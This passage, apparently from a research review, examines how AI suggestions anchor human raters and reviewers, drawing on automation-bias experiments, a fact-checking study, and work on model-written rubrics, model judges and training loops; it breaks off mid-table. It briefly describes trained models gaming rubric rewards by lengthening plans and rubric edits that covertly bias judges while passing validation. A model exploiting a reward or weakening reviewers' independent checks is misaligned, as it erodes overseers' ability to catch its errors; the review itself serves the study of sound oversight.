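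All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, 5 of which GPT-4 had missed: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. The unassisted team had considered these topics important, and annotators firmly defended the policing and surveillance topic in the discussion. Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as rare, but civil society advocacy covered 16.4% of the material in the first set of interviews.

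The experts then used the final list to label paragraphs in four new interviews. Each worked on one interview with GPT-4's suggested labels and another without. Their agreement with GPT-4 averaged a kappa of 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it rose for all four experts. They also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute compared with 96. In a survey afterwards, all four said they would like to use such suggestions in their work, although some still worried about bias.

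### Why the effects differ in size

These studies use different measures of agreement, but a rough comparison is possible by calculating how much of the disagreement with the machine disappeared:

gap closed = (agreement with suggestions − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

This resembles the anchoring index for a single anchor, with complete agreement as the anchor.

| Study | Raters | Agreement without suggestions | Agreement with suggestions | Gap closed |
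|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Majority of five crowd workers | 0.40 | 0.81–0.87 | 68–78% |
| Choi and colleagues | Policy experts | 0.44 | 0.72 | 49% |
| Berzak and colleagues | Trained students | 0.82 | 0.88–0.89 | 32–39% |
| Schulz and colleagues | Medical and teaching experts | 0.40–0.56 | 0.50–0.69 | 13–31% |

The first row is inflated by majority voting. For individual crowd workers, the gap closed could be anywhere from 24% to 68%.

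Raters may rely more on suggestions when a task is subjective, because they have no clear rule to check them against. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI's figure had a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules about which emissions to count. The study had no unassisted group, so we don't know how many of the missed errors people would have made on their own. Subjectivity can't fully explain how much raters rely on suggestions, because the experts in Schulz and colleagues' study had a very subjective task and were influenced least.

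Knowing the subject did little to keep the policy experts from adopting suggested labels. The medical and teaching experts had an additional advantage, because each had labeled around 250 texts by the same scheme before seeing a suggestion. This practice may help people form their own standards, and the students in Berzak and colleagues' study had it too. But the clinicians' earlier accuracy did not predict how much they relied on the software, so skill alone may not be enough to prevent that reliance.

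Moving closer to a machine's labels improves raters' work when the machine is right. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, a language model caught labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for someone who complains that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. Suggestions have also improved since the studies with GPT-4. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that language models now agree with human coders about as well as the coders agree with each other. Models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. On those texts, a single model's suggestion could do the most to replace a range of reasonable views with one.

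Raters agreed unanimously more often when the suggested labels were highlighted in the form than when they were listed in text. When Beck and colleagues made disagreeing more work, by requiring people to enter the right figure after rejecting the AI's, people rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect.

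### From labels to criteria

The findings apply most directly to people who review a model judge's verdicts. A reviewer who sees "criterion met" beside an accept button is seeing a suggested label, and many criteria are as open to interpretation as the labels for the New York conversations.

These results are weaker evidence about raters who receive a model-written rubric without any verdicts, because those raters still have to judge each criterion themselves. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the closest equivalent to a rubric was the set of 20 labels, which community workers had written and the control group also saw. The experiment varied the suggested answers while keeping that set the same. A model-written rubric changes the criteria themselves, and its effect could be larger or smaller.

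The policy experts' topic lists and the second stage of the clinicians' work are the best guides to how people edit a model's draft rubric. In both, people corrected or removed what the machine had supplied more readily than they added what it had missed, as did the software developers who edited Gemini's rubrics. The policy experts recovered the five topics missing from GPT-4's list because half of them had worked without it. Someone who edits a draft rubric alone has no colleagues working without the draft who could notice what it omits.

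## When do raters follow AI help that is wrong?

In most of the labeling studies, the machine's mistakes arose naturally, and the right answer was often debatable. Experiments on automation bias avoid this problem by planting errors that participants can detect. Participants follow many of these errors, but how many depends on what the machine shows them and how easily they can check its output.

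### Simulated flights

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simple flight simulation. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

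The aid gave correct instructions for 88 of 100 events, wrong instructions for six and no message for six. The table uses the detailed results from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct instruction | 83.0 handled correctly | 71.9 handled correctly |
| 6 with no message | 2.4 missed (41%) | 0.2 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 instructions followed (65%) | Not applicable |
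| All 100 | 88.7 handled correctly | 83.7 handled correctly |

People without the aid noticed nearly all of the six unannounced events, so the aid must have caused most of the omission errors. Commission errors were more common. Only one participant made none, and nearly a quarter made all six.

Participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true rate was 94%, so too much faith in the aid does not explain these errors. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

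Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

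In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Students who learned about omission and commission errors followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 among those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must check every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding a second crew member or putting the word "Verify" in each message. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six and occur when people have to remember to check without a message to prompt them.

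### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still follow its mistakes. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In mid-2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Three physicians scored everyone's diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

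The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases for which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

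However, the trial had no group working without AI. A doctor who ignored the bad advice could still score lower than one who was shown a correct diagnosis, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included an unassisted baseline, and wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

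*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effects, which Dratsch and colleagues ran. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
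|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test using only those mammograms would have given little reason to think that the experienced ones were better at resisting errors. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures don't show how often radiologists follow a real product's mistakes.

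### A fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind

These experiments mostly varied whether the machine was right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also varied how much of the machine's work people could see. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users' questions. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

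The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check such sentences in five steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether the evidence supported each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. They then calculated

confidence = valid outputs that gave the most common verdict / all valid outputs

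For example, if 20 of 33 valid outputs for a sentence were "accurate" and 13 were "inaccurate", the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. These confidence scores predicted fairly well how often the AI was right.

Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. In the first wave of the study, 475 people recruited online, who had no special fact-checking skills, were right 75.1% of the time on their own. Taking the majority verdict for each sentence raised their accuracy to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority.

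Jain and colleagues used those 280 sentences for their main test of AI assistance. They ran ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the AI's output. One of the nine saw a "debate", which paired an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate with one that it was inaccurate. All nine assisted groups read warnings that the information could be misleading.

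The researchers counted a display as causing over-reliance if raters who saw it did worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had misjudged. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in five of the ten conditions.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
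| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and (0.698 − 0.605 × 0.86)/0.395 is about 0.45. Seeing the reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong.

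The measure used for suggested labels shows the same difference between displays. Unassisted raters reached the same verdict as the AI on about 58% of the sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts agreed with it on about 74%, which closes 37% of the gap to full agreement. Raters who saw only search results and quotations agreed on about 62%, which closes 9% of the gap, yet they were more accurate overall.

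Showing raters the verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. Raters who saw only the verdict did worse when the AI was wrong, but not significantly. The groups were too small to show that the verdict alone is harmless.

The evidence display was the only one of the nine to raise overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). With that many comparisons, one result this strong could easily be luck. The researchers also classified the AI as right or wrong by its final verdict, but it may have found good evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion. That could explain why quotations did no harm on sentences the AI misjudged.

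Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unassisted raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI had misjudged (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), so they seem to have tried harder. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than those who worked unassisted.

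Warnings may need to be forceful to reduce over-reliance on AI help. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the drawbacks of a cancer-detection aid had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger warning with further instructions reduced over-reliance.

### Sending the uncertain items to people

Jain and colleagues next combined AI and human judgments, using the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority for the other 280 sentences. The AI was right on about 1,513 of the 1,638 sentences it kept. On the rest, unassisted people got about 200 right, while the AI would have got about 169. Total accuracy was therefore (1,513 + 200)/1,918, or 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

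They then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. These raters' majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. This is one of few demonstrations that people can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. However, the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

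The two extra points from evidence are also uncertain. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave, while the later group was open to anyone who had taken part in earlier experiments. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the later group's advantage may have come from practice.

A third wave, with a more practiced pool, makes this explanation more likely. Individual raters without assistance were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy. Adding quotations now raised this only to 90.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Routing the uncertain sentences to people still helped.

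The AI's verdicts now made raters less accurate overall on the uncertain sentences. Practiced raters were right 74.1% of the time on their own and 70.0% when they saw the full output, including the verdict and confidence. The AI had not improved on these sentences, so raters who deferred to it were giving up judgments of their own that were better than before.

### Where a rubric falls between evidence and verdict

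Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance only with displays that included a verdict. A rubric without a model judge's scores gives raters no verdict to copy, so on this evidence it should cause fewer commission errors than a suggested label would. But the rubric also determines what raters check, which could lead to omission errors.

The closest medical equivalent is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the reader to decide whether they show cancer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which correct marks helped people find cancers, but people missed far more cancers when the marks were missing or in the wrong place. In Kunar's own experiments, people who searched each image before the marks appeared missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the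 start. The participants were students with no medical training, so trained readers might be less affected.

Marks can also cause false alarms. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that both missed cancers and false alarms increase when a detection aid fails. The equivalent mistake with a rubric would be penalizing a good answer for failing a needless criterion. A rubric could therefore lead to commission errors even though it contains no verdict on the answer.

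In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) suggest two ways that software marking parts of an image can make readers miss other parts. Examining every mark leaves less time and attention for the rest of the image. A reader may also notice something mildly suspicious, wait to see whether the software marks it, and dismiss it when no mark appears. Similarly, a rater might notice an odd drug dose in a medical answer, find no criterion about doses, and decide that it can't matter much.

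Neither mechanism requires much trust in the machine. Alberdi and colleagues found that breast screening software increased some readers' errors on some cases, and could do so even when readers said they distrusted it. They object to the word "complacency" partly for this reason, and partly because it blames the operator for what may be a problem with the tool.

The DeepMind results provide some evidence against the worry about omissions. The AI had also selected the search results and quotations, and showing them did no detectable harm. But everyone in that study knew they had to judge whether the sentence was true, and they could search for more evidence. A rubric sets the questions, so if it leaves out drug doses, a rater who doesn't think to ask about them won't look for evidence about them.

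That omission errors are the likelier danger with a bare rubric is an inference from these studies, because no published experiment appears to have tested it. A test could use answers with one serious planted fault and randomly give raters a rubric that covers the fault, a rubric that omits it, or no rubric. Everyone would give an overall verdict and list any problems they noticed. The harm from the omission would be

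omission cost = share who miss the fault with the incomplete rubric − share who miss it with no rubric

In the flight simulation, the equivalent difference was 38 percentage points (41% − 3%). To compare this with commission errors, the researchers could add a needless criterion to some rubrics and count how many more raters marked down a good answer for failing it. If that increase were larger than the effect of omissions, the inference would be wrong.

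### When following the machine is reasonable

Following an assistant that is more accurate than the person using it often improves that person's results, so it can be unfair to call this reliance a bias. In the flight simulation, someone who always followed the aid would have handled 88 of 100 events correctly, while people without it averaged about 84. Participants with the aid averaged 88.7, so relying on it helped overall despite its errors.

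Relying on an imperfect aid can also save effort. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that operators know their tools are unreliable but depend on them to free attention for other tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to check, which this argument would explain. The argument fits the flight simulation less well, because people with the aid were no better at the joystick task.

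Whether raters would be more accurate if they copied the AI depends on how accurate it is on the kind of item they are rating. Across all 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind study, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a typical first-wave rater would have done better by copying it than by working alone. On the 280 uncertain sentences, copying the AI would have lowered a typical rater's accuracy from about 67% to 60.5%. Some raters could see that the AI's confidence was low but still relied too much on its verdict.

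The defense is also weak when checking is easy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without checking readily available evidence against it from people who know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. It suggests that the first group may be negligent. The flight-simulation students had only to look at a gauge they knew was accurate, so they have less of an excuse than a rater who would need an hour to check a legal citation.

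Improving the assistant can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kunar describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If the same applies to AI mistakes, people reviewing a very accurate assistant will miss a larger share of its errors, though it will make fewer of them.

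Copying the AI is hardest to defend when the rater's job is to check it. A reviewer who accepted every AI verdict in the DeepMind study would be 87.7% accurate but catch none of the AI's mistakes. Unassisted raters were less accurate overall, but they gave the right answer on 61.5% of the uncertain sentences that the AI had misjudged. Some of the DeepMind researchers have since left to continue this work at a nonprofit they started, Sampura Research. Its announcement, *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, describes oversight by trusted people as "an uncorrelated layer of defense". Copying weakens that defense because it makes people's errors more like the AI's.

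It is often unclear what a model is supposed to be more accurate about when it writes a rubric. A good record in checking facts doesn't show that a model will correctly rank rest breaks against historical detail for elderly visitors on a walking tour. A rater may reasonably use the rubric as a reminder of things to check, but has much less reason to treat anything missing from it as unimportant.

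## What happens when anchored ratings are used to test and train models?

Developers who collect ratings usually see the verdicts and a few agreement figures, but not how each rater reached a verdict. They use this information to decide whether a model judge can replace people or whether the ratings are good enough to train on. If raters copy from the same source, agreement rises whether or not the ratings become more accurate.

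Researchers usually test a model judge by checking whether it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model judges agreed with the combined verdicts of five experts at kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. The researchers took this as support for using the judges on the whole benchmark. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, six annotators each checked 30 responses, using one rubric item per response. They agreed with the model judge 86.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.71.

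The *EUDAIMONIA* annotators and the judge applied the same items, so their agreement shows that they read the items alike, but not that the rubric lists the right ones. Agreement is also much weaker evidence of accuracy if people tend to make the same mistakes as the model, which anchoring makes more likely.

### Two raters and one suggestion

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose raters choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Working alone, each rater is right with probability p. A model's suggestion is right with probability q. Each rater copies the suggestion with probability a and otherwise judges alone, and all errors are independent. Then

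accuracy of one rater = (1 − a)p + aq

With only two verdicts, a rater working alone matches the suggestion if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is

m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A rater who copies always agrees with the model, so

agreement with the model = a + (1 − a)m

Two raters who both copy always agree with each other. If only one copies, they agree with probability m. If neither does, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Altogether,

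agreement between two raters = a² + 2a(1 − a)m + (1 − a)²[p² + (1 − p)²]

Let p = 0.75, q = 0.70 and a = 0.5, so that raters copy half the time from a model slightly less accurate than they are. The table compares these raters with raters who work alone, and with raters who never copy but whose own accuracy has risen to 0.82.

| | Working alone | Copying half the time | More accurate, no copying |
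|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.82 |
| Agreement between two raters | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Model's agreement with that majority | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

Copying lowers each rater's accuracy by only 2.5 points, which a team could easily miss, but it lowers the majority vote's accuracy by about 12 points. Majority voting works well when people make different mistakes, and raters who copy a wrong suggestion all make the same one. When the suggestion is wrong, each rater is right only 37.5% of the time, and a majority of five only 28%.

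The model's true accuracy is 0.70. Unassisted raters make it look less accurate because their mistakes count against it. Raters who copy its answers make it look more accurate, and a developer who treated their majority vote as the correct answer would conclude that the model was right 91% of the time. Such copying can produce a jump like the one Schroeder and colleagues found, where GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 once annotators had seen its labels.

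Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem. If the two verdicts are equally common, kappa between raters still rises from 0.25 to 0.41, because kappa corrects only for matches that happen by chance, not for those that come from a shared source.

Copying from a better model helps individual raters more than it helps the majority. With q = 0.90, each rater's accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.825, but the majority's rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, because the raters also become more alike, which nearly cancels out the benefit of their individual improvement.

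Real raters are selective about what they copy. The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study searched further when the software had failed in a way they recognized. If people copy good suggestions more often than bad ones, the damage is smaller than in this example. A rubric without scores contains no verdict to copy, so for rubrics the "suggestion" has to mean the verdict that the rubric tends to produce.

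### Reliability and validity

The table's last column shows how rubrics could help. Shared criteria can reduce noise by clarifying the task and reminding raters of things they would have forgotten. If a rubric raised each rater's independent accuracy to 0.82, agreement between raters would be 0.70, almost the same as with copying, but the majority would be right 96% of the time instead of 77%. Rater agreement alone can't distinguish these cases, so the rise in kappa from 0.04 to 0.52 in the LMUnit experiment could come from either copying or better accuracy. Agreement with the model does differ, at 0.63 with better accuracy and 0.80 with copying, but interpreting it requires knowing how accurate the model is, which is often what the team wants to find out.

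Educators discuss the same problem in terms of reliability and validity. A grade is reliable if another marker, or the same marker on another day, would give the same grade, and valid if it reflects how good the work is. The evidence on reliability mostly favors rubrics. *What Is a Rubric?* quotes a review by Jonsson and Svingby, which concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are specific to the topic and come with examples or training. *A review of rubric use in higher education* also found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, but called for more attention to validity as well as reliability.

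Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that a fixed list of criteria can produce the wrong grade even if every marker applies it perfectly. Any list includes only some of the possible criteria. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12, while one collection assembled from such rubrics had more than 50. A marker may therefore find that an essay's most important quality isn't on the list, but can't count it because the students were told that only the listed criteria would matter.

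Sadler proposed a strict test of whether a list of criteria is complete enough. Nobody should be able to find or create outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not good. The model-written rubric for the Java request in RubricBench fails the second part of this test, because an answer passed despite falsely claiming to cover every case.

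Sadler also described markers who decide on a grade first and then adjust the criterion scores until they add up to it. A rubric completed this way records a holistic judgment, and the criteria may have had little influence on the grade. Markers also often agree on the overall grade but differ substantially on the separate criteria. So when people rate AI models, agreement on total scores is weak evidence that the criteria produced the agreement.

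These observations come from conversations with academics, and Sadler does not count how often each problem occurs. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 93 excerpts from 27 publications and found that few of the criticisms had direct or strong evidence behind them. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many assumed that teachers use rubrics only for high-stakes tests or final grades. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, the remaining criticisms largely disappear if teachers use rubrics to guide learning instead.

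That defense is less useful for AI evaluation, which is usually done to get the score. Weak evidence for a criticism of rubrics also doesn't show that rubric scores are valid. At least one empirical study supports the critics. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, found that the design of a rubric in a large writing test threatened the validity of its scores. As Suskie (2023) describes it, the replacement rubric dropped the usual grid and had seven levels for vocabulary but only three for paragraphing. Raters then judged each criterion more independently. The grid layout had apparently made scores on different criteria more alike than the essays justified.

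### Agreement among model judges

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well model judges agree with each other and how well they agree with people. Three people and five model judges scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
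|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their shared ratings differed from people's. Adding more judges to the panel wouldn't help, because the average moves toward what the judges have in common. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which the raters could check against definite requirements.

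Mukherjee and colleagues also show that the common practice of comparing a judge with the average of several raters can make the judge look better than it is. For task quality, the judges' correlation with people rose from 0.42 against one person at a time to 0.52 against the average of three. This exceeds the correlation of 0.47 between two people only because an average is less noisy and therefore easier to match. Researchers who compare a judge with a consensus should therefore also report its agreement with each person. The study of scientific laws did this, and each of its five experts agreed with the judges at kappas of 0.66 to 0.88.

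A consistent panel of model judges can still be useful for comparing systems. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did. The researchers attribute this to a pattern the models share and warn against replacing people with such judges. But all three judges and all three annotators ranked the three systems in the same order.

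### Clearer rubrics, same distance from people

If judges disagree because a rubric is vague, rewriting the vague parts should reduce the disagreement. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Agreement Without Alignment*). They split each rubric into small criteria, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those using the judges' stated reasons. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other criteria. Neither set of rewrites used human ratings.

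The clearest result came from a set of news summaries that experts had rated. The researchers measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. Rewriting the disputed criteria raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting other criteria gave an alpha of 0.572. But rewriting the disputed criteria did not detectably change the rank correlation between the judges' combined scores and the experts', which was 0.501 before and 0.494 after.

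Han and Kim explain that an unclear criterion has several possible readings, and disagreement among judges doesn't show which one the experts meant. Rewriting the criterion can commit every judge to a reading the experts didn't share. In an early check, an answer should have met one criterion only if it asked no follow-up questions. Two judges passed an answer that consisted entirely of questions, even though one of them had correctly explained why it failed.

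The other two datasets showed no clear effect. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items, so even a large change would have been hard to see. Agreement with physicians fell slightly there, but not significantly after correction for the number of tests. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the model that rewrote the criteria, which may have made it easier to produce wording they all interpreted the same way. The human ratings were collected before the rubrics were rewritten, so the study can't show how the clearer rubrics would have affected human raters.

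Some rubric changes bring models' ratings closer to people's. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B with existing human ratings of student essays and of answers to instructions. Only the models received the edited rubrics. On one set of essays, where the models judged one criterion at a time, adding context and three scored examples to the rubric raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings of word choice from 0.45 to 0.55. The same additions lowered Llama's correlation from 0.55 to 0.51.

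Breaking a judgment into parts had mixed results. When GPT-4o rated responses to instructions, its correlation with people was 0.54 when it gave one overall score and 0.46 when it answered a yes-or-no question about each requirement in a separate request. The correlation fell to 0.17 when it answered all the questions in one request, because it answered "yes" to nearly all of them. The researchers suspect that weighting every requirement equally also reduced accuracy somewhat, since people don't do this when making an overall judgment.

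The two studies' results probably differ because Huynh and colleagues' edits added information about how people had read the criteria, in the form of example essays with human scores. Han and Kim's method deliberately used no such information. They now suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria and a small set of human ratings to decide what those criteria should mean. But if the people who supply those ratings have already seen the model's scores, their ratings may just reflect the model's own interpretation of the criteria.

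### The rubber-stamp effect

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubber-stamp effect in the evaluation of search engines, where assessors decide which documents are relevant to a query. People who are supposed to check a model's labels trust them too much, and as they tire, they begin to approve the labels passively. The evaluation looks independent because it still has a human step, but its results increasingly match the model's.

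The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes how the effect can spread. A judge scores an answer, a reviewer corrects the score, and the developer gives the corrections back to the judge as examples. If the judge's score led the reviewer to miss an error, the judge receives its own mistake as a human-approved example. The page cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it blindly. Most of the evidence from other tasks shows a weaker effect. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still gave the right answer on about 45% of the sentences it had misjudged.

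Dietz and colleagues also measured what happens when the same model both improves a system and grades it. They used the 60 best entries from a 2024 search competition, which had relevance labels from both people and a language-model tool called Umbrela. On the original entries, people and Umbrela disagreed in 8% of pairs about which system was better. The researchers then used Umbrela's labels to reorder every system's results and graded the systems again, and disagreement rose to 18%.

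Reordering the results by Umbrela's labels did improve the systems by human standards, but Umbrela's scores no longer showed how good the systems were. Umbrela scored twelve of them above 0.95 out of 1, while human labels put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. If the assessors had reviewed Umbrela's labels instead of assigning their own, the gap would probably have been smaller without the systems being any better.

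### From rubrics to trained models

Anchored ratings can affect a new model's training in two ways. In ordinary RLHF, the reward comes from human preferences, so anything that anchors those preferences also affects the reward. Alternatively, developers adjust a model judge until it agrees with human ratings, then use its scores as the reward. Any anchoring in those ratings can then affect training through the judge, even if people never rate the new model's answers during training.

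Rubrics can also serve directly as the reward in training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. One language model extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and another chose the ten best criteria for each goal. A fixed copy of the original model then graded each new plan, and the reward depended on the share of criteria it met.

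Machine learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the study, preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria. The preference figure is more useful here, because approving a criterion is easier than noticing that one is missing. For medicine and other sciences, the researchers report relative gains of 12% to 22%, but a panel of models did that grading, using rubrics extracted in the same way as the training rubrics.

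Training can exaggerate whatever a rubric rewards. In early experiments by Goel and colleagues, the plans became much longer, because a long plan is likely to meet more criteria and model judges tend to prefer length. The researchers responded by penalizing plans over a strict length limit. A habit such as never questioning an impossible request would be harder to notice than length, and developers would have no reason to look for it if the rubric lacked a criterion for it.

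*When Rubrics Backfire*, a 2026 study of model judges, found that natural-looking edits to a rubric could shift a judge's preferences in a consistent direction. The edited rubrics passed standard validation, and the judges did as well as before on benchmarks. But the judges' accuracy on the type of task the researchers targeted fell by up to 27.9%. Models trained on the judges' preferences acquired the same bias.

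Average accuracy can hide a change like this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, found that giving six model judges a model-written rubric changed their accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers by between −0.25 and +3.28 percentage points. The judges also tended to overlook qualities that their rubrics didn't mention, and average accuracy over many pairs is a poor measure of accuracy on the few where such a quality matters most. A developer who saw only the averages could reasonably conclude that the rubric was harmless or slightly helpful.

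### Does the bias grow each time?

The loop closes if the trained model, or one like it, drafts the next set of rubrics. The bias would not necessarily grow without limit. Suppose each new model adds a bias of size d, such as overvaluing neat formatting, and a share c of the previous model's bias survives through the ratings. The bias of the next model is then

bₙ₊₁ = d + cbₙ

If raters keep half of their independence (c = 0.5), the bias goes from d to 1.5d, then 1.75d, and levels off at 2d, twice what one model adds. In general it approaches d/(1 − c), so if raters approve nearly everything, with c = 0.9, it would approach 10d.

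This assumes that training passes on no more bias than the ratings contain. If training exaggerates the bias, as it did with the length of the research plans, c could exceed 1, and the bias would grow with every round. No published study appears to have estimated c for human ratings.

### Which links have evidence from people?

The evidence for the loop comes from different experiments, some with people and some with model judges.

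| Link | Best evidence | Who did the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written criteria lead to worse verdicts than human-written ones | Zhang and colleagues | Two people and seven model judges |
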